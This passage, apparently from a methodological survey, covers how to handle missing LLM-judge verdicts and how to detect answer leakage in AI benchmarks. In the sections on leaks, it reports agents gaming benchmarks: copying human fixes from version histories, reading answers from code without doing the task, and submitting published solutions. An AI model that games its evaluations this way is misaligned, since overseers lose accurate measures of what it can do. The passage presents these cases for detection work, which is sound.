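| Retry, then drop the 10 that still fail (10 of the 20 new verdicts are right) | 250/290 = 86.2% | Up if the last 10 are harder than the rest |
| Use "true" as a default (15 of the 30 claims are true) | 255/300 = 85.0% | Either way, depending on how many of the claims are true |
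| Use the gold label | 270/300 = 90.0% | Up, unless A would have been right on all 30 |
| Use another model's prediction (right on 18) | 258/300 = 86.0% | Towards the other model's accuracy |

B leads if missing verdicts count as wrong, and A leads under the other five rules. This five-to-one count is not evidence that A is better, because anyone could add more rules under which A or B leads.

The right rule depends partly on what happens in use when a verdict is missing. If a service leaves a claim unchecked whenever A returns nothing, A has failed on that claim, and counting it as wrong measures what customers get. If the evaluator's network caused the time-outs, the same rule penalises A for a fault it didn't cause. The same problem arises when an LLM judge fails while grading another system's answers.

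The rule for handling missing verdicts matters less when few are missing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts every unreadable judgement as a safety failure, which could make a model look much less safe than it is. But the paper reports no unreadable judgements among 72,620, so the rule had no effect.

### Best-case and worst-case bounds

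An evaluator can avoid choosing a rule by computing the score under the two most extreme assumptions. With $n$ items, $c$ correct verdicts and $m$ missing ones, the accuracy that a complete set of verdicts would have given must satisfy

$$\frac{c}{n}\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{c+m}{n}$$

System A's bounds are 80.0 and 90.0 percent. B's 82.0 percent lies between them, so the data alone don't determine which system is more accurate on these claims. If both systems had missing verdicts, A's smallest possible lead would be its lower bound minus B's upper bound.

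A leads if it would have been right on at least 7 of the 30 missing claims, or 23 percent. It was right on 89 percent of the others, so B can be ahead only if the missing claims are much harder for A. After the retries in the table, A has 250 correct verdicts and 10 missing, so its bounds on accuracy narrow to 83.3 and 86.7 percent, and A leads on these 300 claims whatever the last 10 verdicts would have been. Still, a lead of 1.3 points on 300 claims is well within sampling error.

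In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and measured how much more often a judge's verdict changed than when they reran an identical prompt. In 153 of the 735 pairs of verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash, the verdict under the reworded policy was unreadable. Dropping those pairs gives an excess rate of 7.6 percent, while counting each as a changed verdict gives 26.6 percent. On the researchers' overall reliability score, from 0 to 1, Gemini gets 0.41 under the first rule and 0.03 under the second. DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 0.28, so the rule determines which of the two looks more reliable.

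The true range is wider than the published range of 7.6 to 26.6 percent. The 7.6 percent figure excludes the unreadable pairs. If none of them had changed, the rate would be about 5.8 percent. The 26.6 percent figure excludes another 55 items for which the original policy gave no usable baseline.

Counting a failure as a changed verdict is also open to a fair objection. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests judges with reworded prompts, argues that a judge that refuses one version has not given two conflicting verdicts. Treating refusal as a separate verdict would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would then look perfectly consistent. *JudgeSense* therefore compares judges only on items that all of them answered, and also reports a figure that counts every refusal as disagreement.

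Comparing B's accuracy on the claims that A answered with its accuracy on those A didn't can show whether the missing claims are hard. Suppose B was right on 234 of the 270 claims that A answered (86.7 percent) but on only 12 of the other 30 (40 percent). The missing claims are then much harder, at least for B, and dropping them inflates A's accuracy. If A would also have been right on 12 of them, its accuracy would be 84.0 percent, and its lead over B would be 2 points instead of 7.

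### When bounds are too wide

Gold labels, like verdicts, can be missing. A bank, for example, may not learn for months whether a payment was fraudulent. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, compute the same kind of bounds for a classifier whose test set lacks some gold labels. The best case assumes that every missing label matches the classifier's output, and the worst case assumes that none does. With 10 to 30 percent of labels missing, they consider the bounds too loose to be useful. For accuracy, the gap between the bounds equals the share of labels that are missing, so their objection is reasonable unless the difference found is very large.

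Their alternative is *multiple imputation*, which estimates the probability of each missing label, draws labels at random with those probabilities, and computes the score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of plausible scores. In their experiments, the distribution's centre and shape were generally right, even when the chance that a label was missing depended on the label itself.

However, the distribution is reliable only if the probabilities are. Suppose an evaluator of system A assumes that each missing verdict has the same 88.9 percent chance of being right as the recorded ones. About 95 percent of the imputed scores then fall between 87.8 and 90.0 percent. With a 50 percent chance, which Dervovic and Cashmore suggest for labels about which nothing is known, the range is 83.2 to 86.8 percent. The ranges don't overlap. Each is narrow because it reflects only random variation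 in the imputed verdicts, not the much larger uncertainty about which probability to use.

### Gaps that follow difficulty

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the items, as when a server fails for a minute. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the language of a question. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps still depend on the missing value itself. Dropping items is safe in the first case, and in the second an evaluator can correct for the gaps by reweighting. The third case is the most troublesome, and the recorded data usually can't rule it out.

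The first case may be uncommon for LLM judges. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that the rate of unreadable output depended on the language, the prompt and the model. Some judges also returned empty replies in a valid format, which a format check alone would miss. If a judge fails mostly on one language, dropping the failures changes the mix of languages in the test, and two judges' scores may cover quite different sets of questions.

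*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defends dropping failures better than most papers do. Fewer than 3 percent of each judge's outputs were unreadable, and the rate of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between original and altered inputs. Similar rates don't prove that the same kinds of items failed. The low failure rate is the stronger argument because it would limit the bias in an accuracy score to 3 percentage points.

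Jiang and colleagues' study of confidence routing shows how to locate the gaps. The most confident agent's answer was unreadable in 14.9 percent of 11,122 turns, but in only 0.7 percent of turns where another agent had proposed a correct answer. Most of the failures came from turns in which no agent proposed anything readable, so no routing rule could have done better on those turns.

The gaps still affect the level of the scores. Jiang and colleagues left out the 1,469 turns without a readable proposal when they compared the most confident agent (49.7 percent right) with a random one (49.0 percent). Counting those turns as wrong would reduce the figures to 43.1 and 42.5 percent, so the comparison hardly changes. Both versions are legitimate, but the lower figures show how often the agents produce a correct answer.

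### JuryProbe's procedure and the limits of retrying

Zhou and Lin handle missing verdicts in a way that other evaluators could copy:

1. The prompt asks for one word, "true" or "false", and a strict parser accepts nothing else as a verdict.
2. An output without a valid verdict counts as a parse failure. Nobody interprets it by hand.
3. The pipeline retries failures with the same prompt.
4. The researchers report how many failures remain.
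5. Any verdict that is still missing stays missing. The pipeline doesn't fill it with a gold label or an estimate.

For the judges with references, no failures remained among the 1,800 verdicts in the Number family or the 1,800 in the Entity family. On SciFact, one of the 1,140 verdicts without references was still missing. One missing vote can change the decision on at most one claim, so it could move an accept rate on SciFact by at most half a percentage point.

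Retrying with the same prompt matters because a reworded prompt might produce different verdicts, and only the failed items would receive it. The retries also depend only on whether a verdict is readable, not on whether it is correct, unlike the stopping rules in the self-correction studies.

Retrying can still bias a result if judges fail more often on hard items. Suppose a judge shown false claims answers "false" 60 percent of the time, "true" 20 percent of the time, and otherwise writes that it can't be sure, which the parser rejects. If each retry is a fresh draw with the same probabilities, retrying until every claim has a verdict removes the judge's doubt from the data and raises the false-accept rate from 20 to 25 percent, because a quarter of the readable verdicts are "true". The right figure is 25 percent if the service will also retry, and 20 percent if it will reject any claim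 without a clear verdict.

Even at settings meant to remove randomness, a retry can differ from the first attempt. When Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times at such settings, between 0.7 and 6.8 percent of the pairs of verdicts conflicted, depending on the judge. Retries can also fail, as the 153 unreadable pairs for Gemini remained after up to two retries. Evaluators should therefore report the number of failures both before and after retrying. Zhou and Lin give only the number after retrying, so readers can't tell how many of the 3,600 verdicts came from a second attempt.

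### An imputed number that decides a finding

Evaluators sometimes have to impute a quantity that a paper didn't report. In an audit published in August 2026, Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model, which uses less memory, performs as well as the original. Singh checked whether each claim was based on enough test items to establish that the two models' accuracies were within 2 percentage points of each other.

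The answer depends on the *discordance rate* $p_d$, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success when the models are truly equal, the number of items needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.02}\right)^2 p_d \approx 15{,}457\,p_d$$

None of the 16 sources reported this rate, so Singh imputed it as the median of the most similar cases in a collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. Five claims lacked other necessary information. Ten of the remaining 11 had enough items. The other used 1,838 items but needed 2,010 at an imputed rate of 0.130.

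The verdict reverses if the rate is below 0.1189. Of the 792 comparisons behind the imputed value, 345 had a lower rate, so a reversal is quite plausible. Singh therefore treats the result as dependent on the imputed rate and does not conclude that the test was too small. The other ten claims had enough items at both the first and third quartiles of the rates used for them.

Varying an imputed value resembles a threshold sweep, but solving for the value at which the finding changes is often more useful, because readers can compare that value with what they know. For system A, this is the same as calculating how many of its missing verdicts would have to be right for the finding to change.

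### Imputation that mixes calibration and test data

Imputation can also leak information between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose a fact-checker returns verdicts on 160 of 200 test claims and is right on 120. A script uses *nearest-neighbour imputation* to fill each of the 40 gaps with the gold label of the most similar other claim. The test set contains a paraphrase of each of the 40 claims. If the script searches the whole dataset, it finds the paraphrase, which has the same gold label, so all 40 filled-in verdicts are right and the reported accuracy is 80 percent. If it searches only the calibration set, the most similar claim is about something else and its label matches in, say, 24 cases, so the reported accuracy is 72 percent.

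The script never copied a claim's own gold label, so a search for direct copying would find nothing. Even the 72 percent figure partly measures the imputation method instead of the fact-checker, but it uses no test labels.

Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, describe a subtler form of leakage that involves no labels. A script fills in missing input values with a weighted average over the nearest neighbours in the full dataset before the data is split. Items on each side of the split then contain values computed from items on the other. In a judge pipeline, a missing calibration score might be computed from three test items, and the evaluator would then choose a threshold that partly reflects test scores. They cite a review that found at least three published studies with leakage from imputation.

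Any preprocessing step, not just imputation, risks leakage if its settings come from data that include the test items. Evaluators should split the data first, fit the imputation method on the calibration set alone, and then apply it unchanged to the test set. In cross-validation, they should refit it in every round.

As their one exception, Apicella and colleagues allow a method to use the inputs of every item, but not the test labels, if the only goal is to label a fixed, complete collection, such as a library's existing books. They allow this because the method will have the same inputs in practice.

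### Valid imputation with a judge and a human sample

Imputation can be sound if the evaluator measures its errors on a random sample. This is most useful when the gold labels come from people and are too expensive to collect for every item. An LLM judge grades every item, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator uses the average difference between the two on that sample to correct the judge's overall average. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

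Let $\hat Y$ be the judge's verdict and $Y$ the human one, each 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $n$ items that only the judge has graded and $m$ that both have graded, the estimate in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

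The first term is the judge's average, and the second is its average error. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because a random sample measures the judge's error correctly on average.

Suppose a judge grades 2,200 answers from a chatbot, and people grade a random 200 of them. On the other 2,000, the judge marks 80 percent as correct. On the 200, both mark 134 as correct and 34 as wrong. The judge alone marks 26 as correct, and the people alone mark 6. The judge's average error is therefore (26 − 6)/200, or 10 points, and the corrected accuracy is 70 percent. The table compares this with other ways to use the same data:

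| Method | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | ±1.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Correction from the judge's error rates | 70.0% | ±9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.0% | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 70.0% | ±5.2 points |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is wrong. The third method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects the judge's acceptance rate using how often it accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference, and here it is worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, about 0.63 in this example, so that a poor judge has less influence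 on the estimate.

The gain over human labels alone is modest because this judge isn't very good, with a squared correlation of 0.36 between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using the method only when this value is at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. His software also doesn't report results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

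The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect", and this held for many measures of agreement. One plausible reason is that an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant. Evaluators comparing two systems should therefore collect human labels for both.

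### Planning the human sample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the same problem as a two-stage design, in which the evaluator decides in advance how likely each item is to get a human rating. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the human rating predicted from the judge's, $\pi_i$ the probability that a person rates item $i$, and $\delta_i$ 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise. For an average over $N$ items, the estimate is

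$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Y_i+\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i-\hat Y_i\right)\right]$$

An item with a one-in-ten chance of human review represents ten items, so its correction counts ten times. Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because it works if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so they are known.

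If every item has the same chance of review, the $n$ human ratings are as precise as $n^*$ human ratings without a judge, where

$$n^* = \frac{N}{1+\left(\frac{N}{n}-1\right)(1-\rho^2)}$$

and $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation. In the chatbot example, the 200 human labels are worth about 297. With a better judge, at a squared correlation of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings. More judge ratings can't bring the human number below 60, because the limit is $n^*(1-\rho^2)$.

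Giving items unequal chances of review saves more reviews when the judge is good at some kinds of item and bad at others. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items and squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Reviewing 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, is as precise as 200 human ratings. With equal chances, the formula requires about 101 reviews, so the saving is small even here. A poor split, with 150 reviews from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195 reviews to reach the same precision.

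All these methods assume that the human labels are right and that the labelled items were chosen at random. They also assume that nobody has tuned the judge on the labelled sample, since tuning would make its errors smaller there than elsewhere. A company can easily break the assumption of random selection by asking people to review only the answers that the judge rejected. In the chatbot example, people would mark 15 percent of those answers as correct, and the first formula would raise the judge's figure from 80 percent to 95, when the true figure is about 70. The company can review more of the rejected answers if it also reviews a random share of the accepted ones and weights each answer to account for its chance of selection.

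The same design can handle missing judge verdicts. An evaluator can give every item without a verdict a fixed value, such as 0.5, and include those items in the random human sample. Even if the value is a poor guess, the correction removes its bias along with the judge's. This is safe only if the evaluator chooses the value without looking at the human labels. Estimates become less precise if many verdicts are missing.

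## Finding leaked answers in prompts, files and scoring code

An answer can leak into a score even if no script fills blanks with gold labels. The tested system may find the answer in its instructions, an error message or a file, or a confidence score may come from the same data as the gold labels. These leaks are harder to notice because every step runs as planned and the system produces its own output.

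### Answers in task text and error messages

Bug reports often name the faulty file, which spoils any test of whether a model can find it. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave language models a software project's name and the text of a bug report. The models had up to three guesses to predict which files programmers had changed to fix the bug. To test whether models do unusually well on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark whose answers they may have memorised, the researchers matched 199 of its reports with 199 others from the same projects.

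Before comparing the two groups, they searched every report for leaked answers, meaning the path or name of a changed file. At least one appeared in 63 of the 199 benchmark reports (31.7 percent) and 57 of the 199 control reports (28.6 percent). They dropped the 98 pairs in which either report contained a leaked answer, and one more pair because both reports described the same bug. On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71 percent of benchmark reports and 61 percent of control reports. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 points, so it remains unclear whether the success rates differ between the two groups.

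This leak distorts the scores more than the gap between them. If GPT-4.1 always succeeded when the report named the file, and otherwise did as well as on the 100 clean pairs, its scores on all the reports would be about 80 and 72 percent. Each would be roughly 10 points too high, but the gap would change by only 2 points, because the leak is about equally common in both groups. Removing the leaky pairs left benchmark reports that were much shorter than the ones removed (172 words against 328), so the result may not apply to long reports.

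A leak that mainly helps one side of a comparison can do more damage. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) tested how AI agents recover when an online recipe service rejects their request. The service returned a generic error message in one condition and explained the problem in plain English in another. In the third, it added a structured suggestion that the agent could copy into its next request.

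In an early version of the experiment, the plain-English explanations worked about as well as the structured suggestions. Canedo and Chethan traced this to two leaks. The plain-English messages contained the exact fix, such as the brand of certified flour that the service would accept. The test script also pasted each task's success criteria into the prompt in all three conditions. These were notes for the experimenters, and one of them said that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. After the two researchers removed both leaks, the success rates over 30 attempts were:

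| Model | Generic error | Plain-English explanation | Structured suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is significant for both Claude models but not for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.435). Here the leaks had hidden a difference, so evaluators need to check the control condition for leaks as carefully as the condition they hope will do better.

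The way Canedo and Chethan found the leaks is a little worrying, though. They noticed the success criteria only because fixing the error messages hadn't widened the gap as much as expected. Someone who searches for leaks until the result looks right will tend to miss the ones that favour their own method. It is better to finish the search before looking at any results.

The repaired experiment also tests something other than the claim in the paper's title, that structure beats verbosity. Only the structured condition now contains the fix, so the gap mostly measures the value of giving agents the answer. A test of format would need the same fix in both conditions, written as prose in one and in structured form in the other, with prompts that don't reveal it. The early version came closer, but its prompts revealed the fix in every condition.

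### Answers in files, names and search results

An agent that can open files may come across the answer while doing ordinary work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent had to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the final plot. The label was written in the plotting program, so the agent read it there and never ran the programs. The paper also describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that looked through a project's later version history and copied the human fix.

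Item names and order can also give answers away. If a file lists 150 true claims followed by 150 false ones, a rule that accepts the first half gets every claim right without reading any of them. A judge that sees the claims in batches could pick up the same pattern, and a name like "corrupted_017" reveals the label directly. Shuffling the items and giving them random names before any system sees them prevents this. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model builds software for a simulated customer, kept one log file out of the model's reach because the file's name alone would have revealed that the customer was simulated.

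Web search gives an agent many more places to find leaked answers. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks on one search service. Seven searches led directly to the answer, 23 led to part of it, and 10 did not lead to it. These results show what an agent could find, but not whether any agent found it. A model may also have memorised an answer during training, which no check of the pipeline can rule out. Yang and colleagues also reviewed nine benchmark set-ups on a public leaderboard for leaks through three routes: training, search and the pipeline itself. They could not rule out any of the three routes for any set-up. They confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all in the pipeline.

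Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an auditor should establish separately that the answer was available to the agent, that the agent used it, and that this raised the score. An agent may open a file of answers and ignore it, or copy answers and get no credit for them. In one case where all three conditions held, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting procedure submitted the best published solution, with no sign of having worked it out, and received full marks.

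### Scores and labels with a shared source

A confidence score can look more reliable than it is when it comes from the same source as the gold labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. For each question, the system writes 50 candidate queries, runs them on a database and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group, and its confidence is the share of candidates in that group. The gold label depends on the same database, because an answer counts as correct if it returns the same result there as a reference query.

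Two queries with different meanings sometimes return the same result by coincidence. Suppose a question asks how many customers live in Paris, and some candidate queries count all customers in France. If every French customer in the database lives in Paris, the right and wrong queries return the same number. They end up in one large group, which raises the system's confidence, and the label marks the wrong query as correct. Because the same coincidence affects both the confidence score and the label, confidence appears to predict correctness better than it does.

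Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark's single database with a test suite of several databases, on which such coincidences are rarer. Both the groups and the labels can come from either source. They tried four consistency scores on four models, and in all 16 combinations the score looked better when the labels came from the same source as the groups. Scores based on the probability the model assigned to its own query, which don't use a database, never showed this pattern.

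Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing either set of labels. Under the test suite's labels, forming the groups with the suite instead of the single database raised AUROC by about 9 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 points for XiYan-32B. Under the experts' labels, the gains were 7.0 and 1.5 points, and the interval for XiYan-32B, from −1.2 to 4.3, excludes 8.3. The improvement was therefore mostly real for Kwai-32B and mostly an artefact for XiYan-32B, but the suite's labels alone were not enough to distinguish the two cases.

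Liu and colleagues also used the single database's labels to set a confidence threshold that should have limited wrong answers to 10 percent of all questions, but according to the experts, the actual rates were 17.2 and 20.0 percent. The same kind of problem would arise if an LLM judge supplied both a router's confidence scores and the gold labels. The remedy in both cases would be to get labels from another source, at least for a sample.

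### Searching for leaks

Four procedures, from cheapest to most demanding to interpret, cover most of these routes.

**String search.** The evaluator collects everything the system can access, including prompts, tool outputs, error messages, file names and file contents, and searches it for the gold answers. Canedo and Chethan's script takes the accepted fixes directly from the code that checks the agents' requests, so its list of search strings stays up to date. The list also includes strings that give away an answer without matching it exactly, such as the ratio "1.625" in a task about scaling a recipe. The script runs before every evaluation and blocks the evaluation if it finds a match.

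A string search can't find hints that are worded differently from the answer, so Yang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds. In Canedo and Chethan's meringue task, naming the problem was enough for agents to fix it, although the message contained none of the listed answers. String search also fails for answers such as "true" and "false", which occur everywhere. For these answers, the evaluator can put a long random string in every file that holds gold labels and search for that string instead. A match means part of a label file has reached the system.

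Someone then has to read each match in context. Srivastava and colleagues designed their search to flag too much rather than too little, and none of its 348 hits across seven tasks was a real leak. For example, the search flagged the phrase "ground truth", which the models used for test cases they had made up themselves.

A clean result like this is evidence only about the strings on the list. The benchmark's design is better evidence against leakage. The model under test receives a copy of the task description that contains only fields on an approved list, so a field added later stays hidden by default. For most tasks, the benchmark loads the evaluation data only after the model's workspace has shut down.

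**Transcript review by a model.** Agents can produce far more text than people can read, so Mohl and colleagues had language models look for signs that an agent had access to the answer. They compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 333 transcripts. The table applies the resulting error rates to an invented set of 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a leak:

| Reviewer | Leaks found | Clean transcripts flagged |
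|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 of 50 | 152 of 950 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 950 |
| Flagged by either | 38 of 50 | 190 of 950 |

The two reviewers together still miss about a quarter of the leaks, and most of their flags are false alarms that a person has to read. The real error rates may be somewhat higher, because the human graders could see the models' verdicts when they made their own.

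The share of leaks that a reviewer finds determines how many transcripts an evaluator needs. If a fraction $v$ of transcripts contain a leak and the reviewer finds a fraction $s$ of them, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is

$$(1-vs)^n$$

To rule out a leak rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a reviewer who finds 80 percent of leaks has to read about 75 transcripts without finding one. A reviewer who finds half of them has to read about 120, and one who finds 42 percent, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 does, has to read about 141.

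Reading transcripts can't uncover a fault in scoring code that the agent never touches, or an answer that a model recalls without comment. Even visible recall can be ambiguous. In a test of exploiting security flaws, one model wrote down a secret key that it had not discovered during the task, and the human grader wasn't sure whether to count this as a leak.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks scoring code by having a language model read each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment together. Checking 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15. Most of the problems this finds cause correct answers to be rejected, rather than leaking answers. For instance, one scoring script looked for drug names although the instructions had asked for chemical notation.

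**A trivial agent.** The last procedure is to submit work from an agent that can't know the answer and see whether it scores more than it should. The expected score is 25 percent for guessing on four-option questions and zero for an empty file. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, did this with a benchmark of their own, in which agents download trade records through an unreliable connection, clean them and submit them with a report. These were the scores out of 100, with the two language models and the script averaged over the benchmark and the other three submissions scored individually:

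| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi and Claude (each) | 97.5 |
| Script with no language model | 96.8 |
| Correct records | 98.7 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 98.7 |
| Empty file with a tidy report | 64.8 |

The last two rows show that the scoring code compared each submission with its own report and never with the true records. The script's score shows a separate fault. The benchmark's software handled retries, duplicates and submission for the models, so they had little left to do well or badly. In a follow-up test, all seven models still tied when only the scoring was corrected. When the researchers also had the models do this work themselves, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

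A trivial agent, such as one that submits nothing, finds only the shortcuts that take no skill. It would have scored zero on SWE-bench Verified while capable agents were copying fixes from the projects' version histories.

### Changing the labels to see what else changes

These searches depend on recognising a leak. Another approach is to alter the gold labels and check whether anything changes that shouldn't. In a *label-change test*, the evaluator does the following:

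1. Run the pipeline up to the final scoring step, and save every prompt, verdict and routing decision.
2. Replace a random half of the test set's gold labels with wrong ones.
3. Run the pipeline again, reusing the saved model output wherever the input is the same.
4. Compare the two sets of files, which should be identical.

Reusing saved outputs matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, creating differences unrelated to the labels. The calibration labels stay unchanged because they are supposed to influence thresholds. Changing a random half of the other labels is safer than reversing them all. In a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, reversing every label would leave the totals unchanged, so a script that used the totals would still pass.

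Deleting the labels is quicker, because a step that uses them will usually crash. However, a script with a default for missing data may keep running without warning.

The label-change test would have caught the simulated verdicts in JuryProbe and the stopping rules in the self-correction studies, since both followed the gold labels. It misses answers that reach the system from anywhere other than the label file. For example, a prompt that contains the answer stays the same when the label file changes. The text-to-SQL systems would also pass, because their groups come from the database, not the label file.

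A *shuffle test* also starts by altering the labels, but looks at the final score. The evaluator shuffles the gold labels among the test items, runs the whole pipeline and scores it against the shuffled labels. Accuracy should fall to chance. If a share $p$ of the labels are "true" and the pipeline outputs "true" for a share $q$ of the items, chance is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

This is 50 percent when half the labels are "true", but 68 percent when both shares are 80 percent.

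In the earlier fact-checker example, the script filled 400 of 2,000 verdicts with gold labels. If half the claims are true, about 800 of the 1,600 real verdicts match by luck after a shuffle, but all 400 filled-in ones still match because the script copies whatever the label file contains. Accuracy is then 60 percent instead of 50, far outside the sampling error of about 1 point. With only 20 filled-in verdicts, it would be 50.5 percent, which a single shuffle can't distinguish from chance. The label-change test would still find every one of those 20 whose label was changed, because it compares files exactly.

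The evaluator has to shuffle the gold labels before the pipeline runs. If the shuffle happens after the verdicts are final, accuracy falls to chance whether or not there was a leak.

Yang and colleagues used a related check on a scorer meant to detect whether a model had reproduced the accepted fix for a bug. They scored the models' responses against fixes for other bugs, and the scorer correctly reported no matches. But it hardly ever reported matches with the right fixes either. Human reviewers agreed that five of the responses they examined reproduced the fix, and the scorer detected only one of them. A scorer that almost never reports a match passes this test easily, so it should also be tested on known matches.

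### Shuffled confidence and planted leaks

Confidence scores can be shuffled as well as labels. In their study of agents that take turns to speak, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a correct proposal had higher confidence than a wrong one from the same turn, counting ties as half, and got 0.570. When they shuffled the confidence scores among the proposals in each turn and kept the labels fixed, the figure fell to 0.5, as it should if the measure depends only on confidence.

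The evaluator has to choose a shuffle that matches the claim being tested. After a shuffle within turns, AUROC over all proposals would probably still be above 0.5 even without a leak, because turns with easy questions would keep their higher confidence scores. To test whether confidence carries any information at all, the evaluator has to shuffle across questions.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which they call a noisy oracle. They replaced each confidence score with 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one, then added random noise with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5. The measure rose towards 1, so it does respond when the confidence scores contain the answer.

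The share of turns in which the chosen agent was correct could rise much less. On turns with at least one readable proposal, choosing by the agents' real confidence was correct 49.7 percent of the time. A perfect choice would have reached only 54.9 percent, because often no agent had proposed a correct answer. An evaluator who tracked only this share might miss a leak that gave the answer away completely.

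By calculation, a correct proposal outranks a wrong one about 92 percent of the time even at the noisy oracle's highest noise level. The test therefore shows that the measure detects a strong signal, but not that it would detect one as weak as the real signal of 0.570.

A noisy oracle is one kind of *planted leak*, in which the evaluator deliberately inserts an answer and checks that the audit finds it. For a string search, this could mean hiding gold answers in 20 places across prompts, error messages and file names. If the search misses any, it needs work, but even a search that finds all 20 could still miss up to 14 percent of similar leaks, at 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the search would have to find all of 59 planted leaks.

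Evaluators also tend to plant the kinds of leaks they already have in mind. Mohl and colleagues planted faults in benchmarks while building their reviewers, because natural examples were rare, but measured the reviewers' accuracy only on natural faults. GPT-5.4 missed 30 percent of the natural leaks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 58 percent. Their success rates would probably have been higher on planted leaks.

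### Which leaks to look for first

The largest distortions occur when agents can access the answer itself. Shao and colleagues measure the effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they had both scores, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00, or 45 to 100 percent of full marks if the maximum is 1. These are cases in which an agent exploited a leak, so they indicate how much a leak can raise a score, but not how much it usually does.

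Leaks during data preparation tend to be smaller, and they differ a lot. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five of them on eight datasets, using three standard classifiers and five random splits of each dataset. Every run with a leak had a clean counterpart on the same split, which makes 600 comparisons. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points:

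| Leak | Change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding that includes test labels | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection that includes test labels | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of test items in the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling that includes test inputs | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Median imputation that includes test inputs | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

*Target encoding* replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the items in it. *Feature selection* keeps the input columns that best predict the labels. When either includes the test labels, chance patterns in the test set look like real ones. Scaling and median imputation use the test inputs but not the test labels, so they reveal much less about the answers. Filling a missing verdict with a gold label is also imputation, but it is one of the worst leaks.

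How much each leak inflates the score depends on the data and the model. Target encoding inflated AUROC by 5.87 points when each category had about two items, but by only 0.61 points when each had 50, because an item's own label then makes up much less of the average. Copied test items raised scores by 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and by 0.65 points for logistic regression. On datasets where the clean score was already close to perfect, scores could hardly rise.

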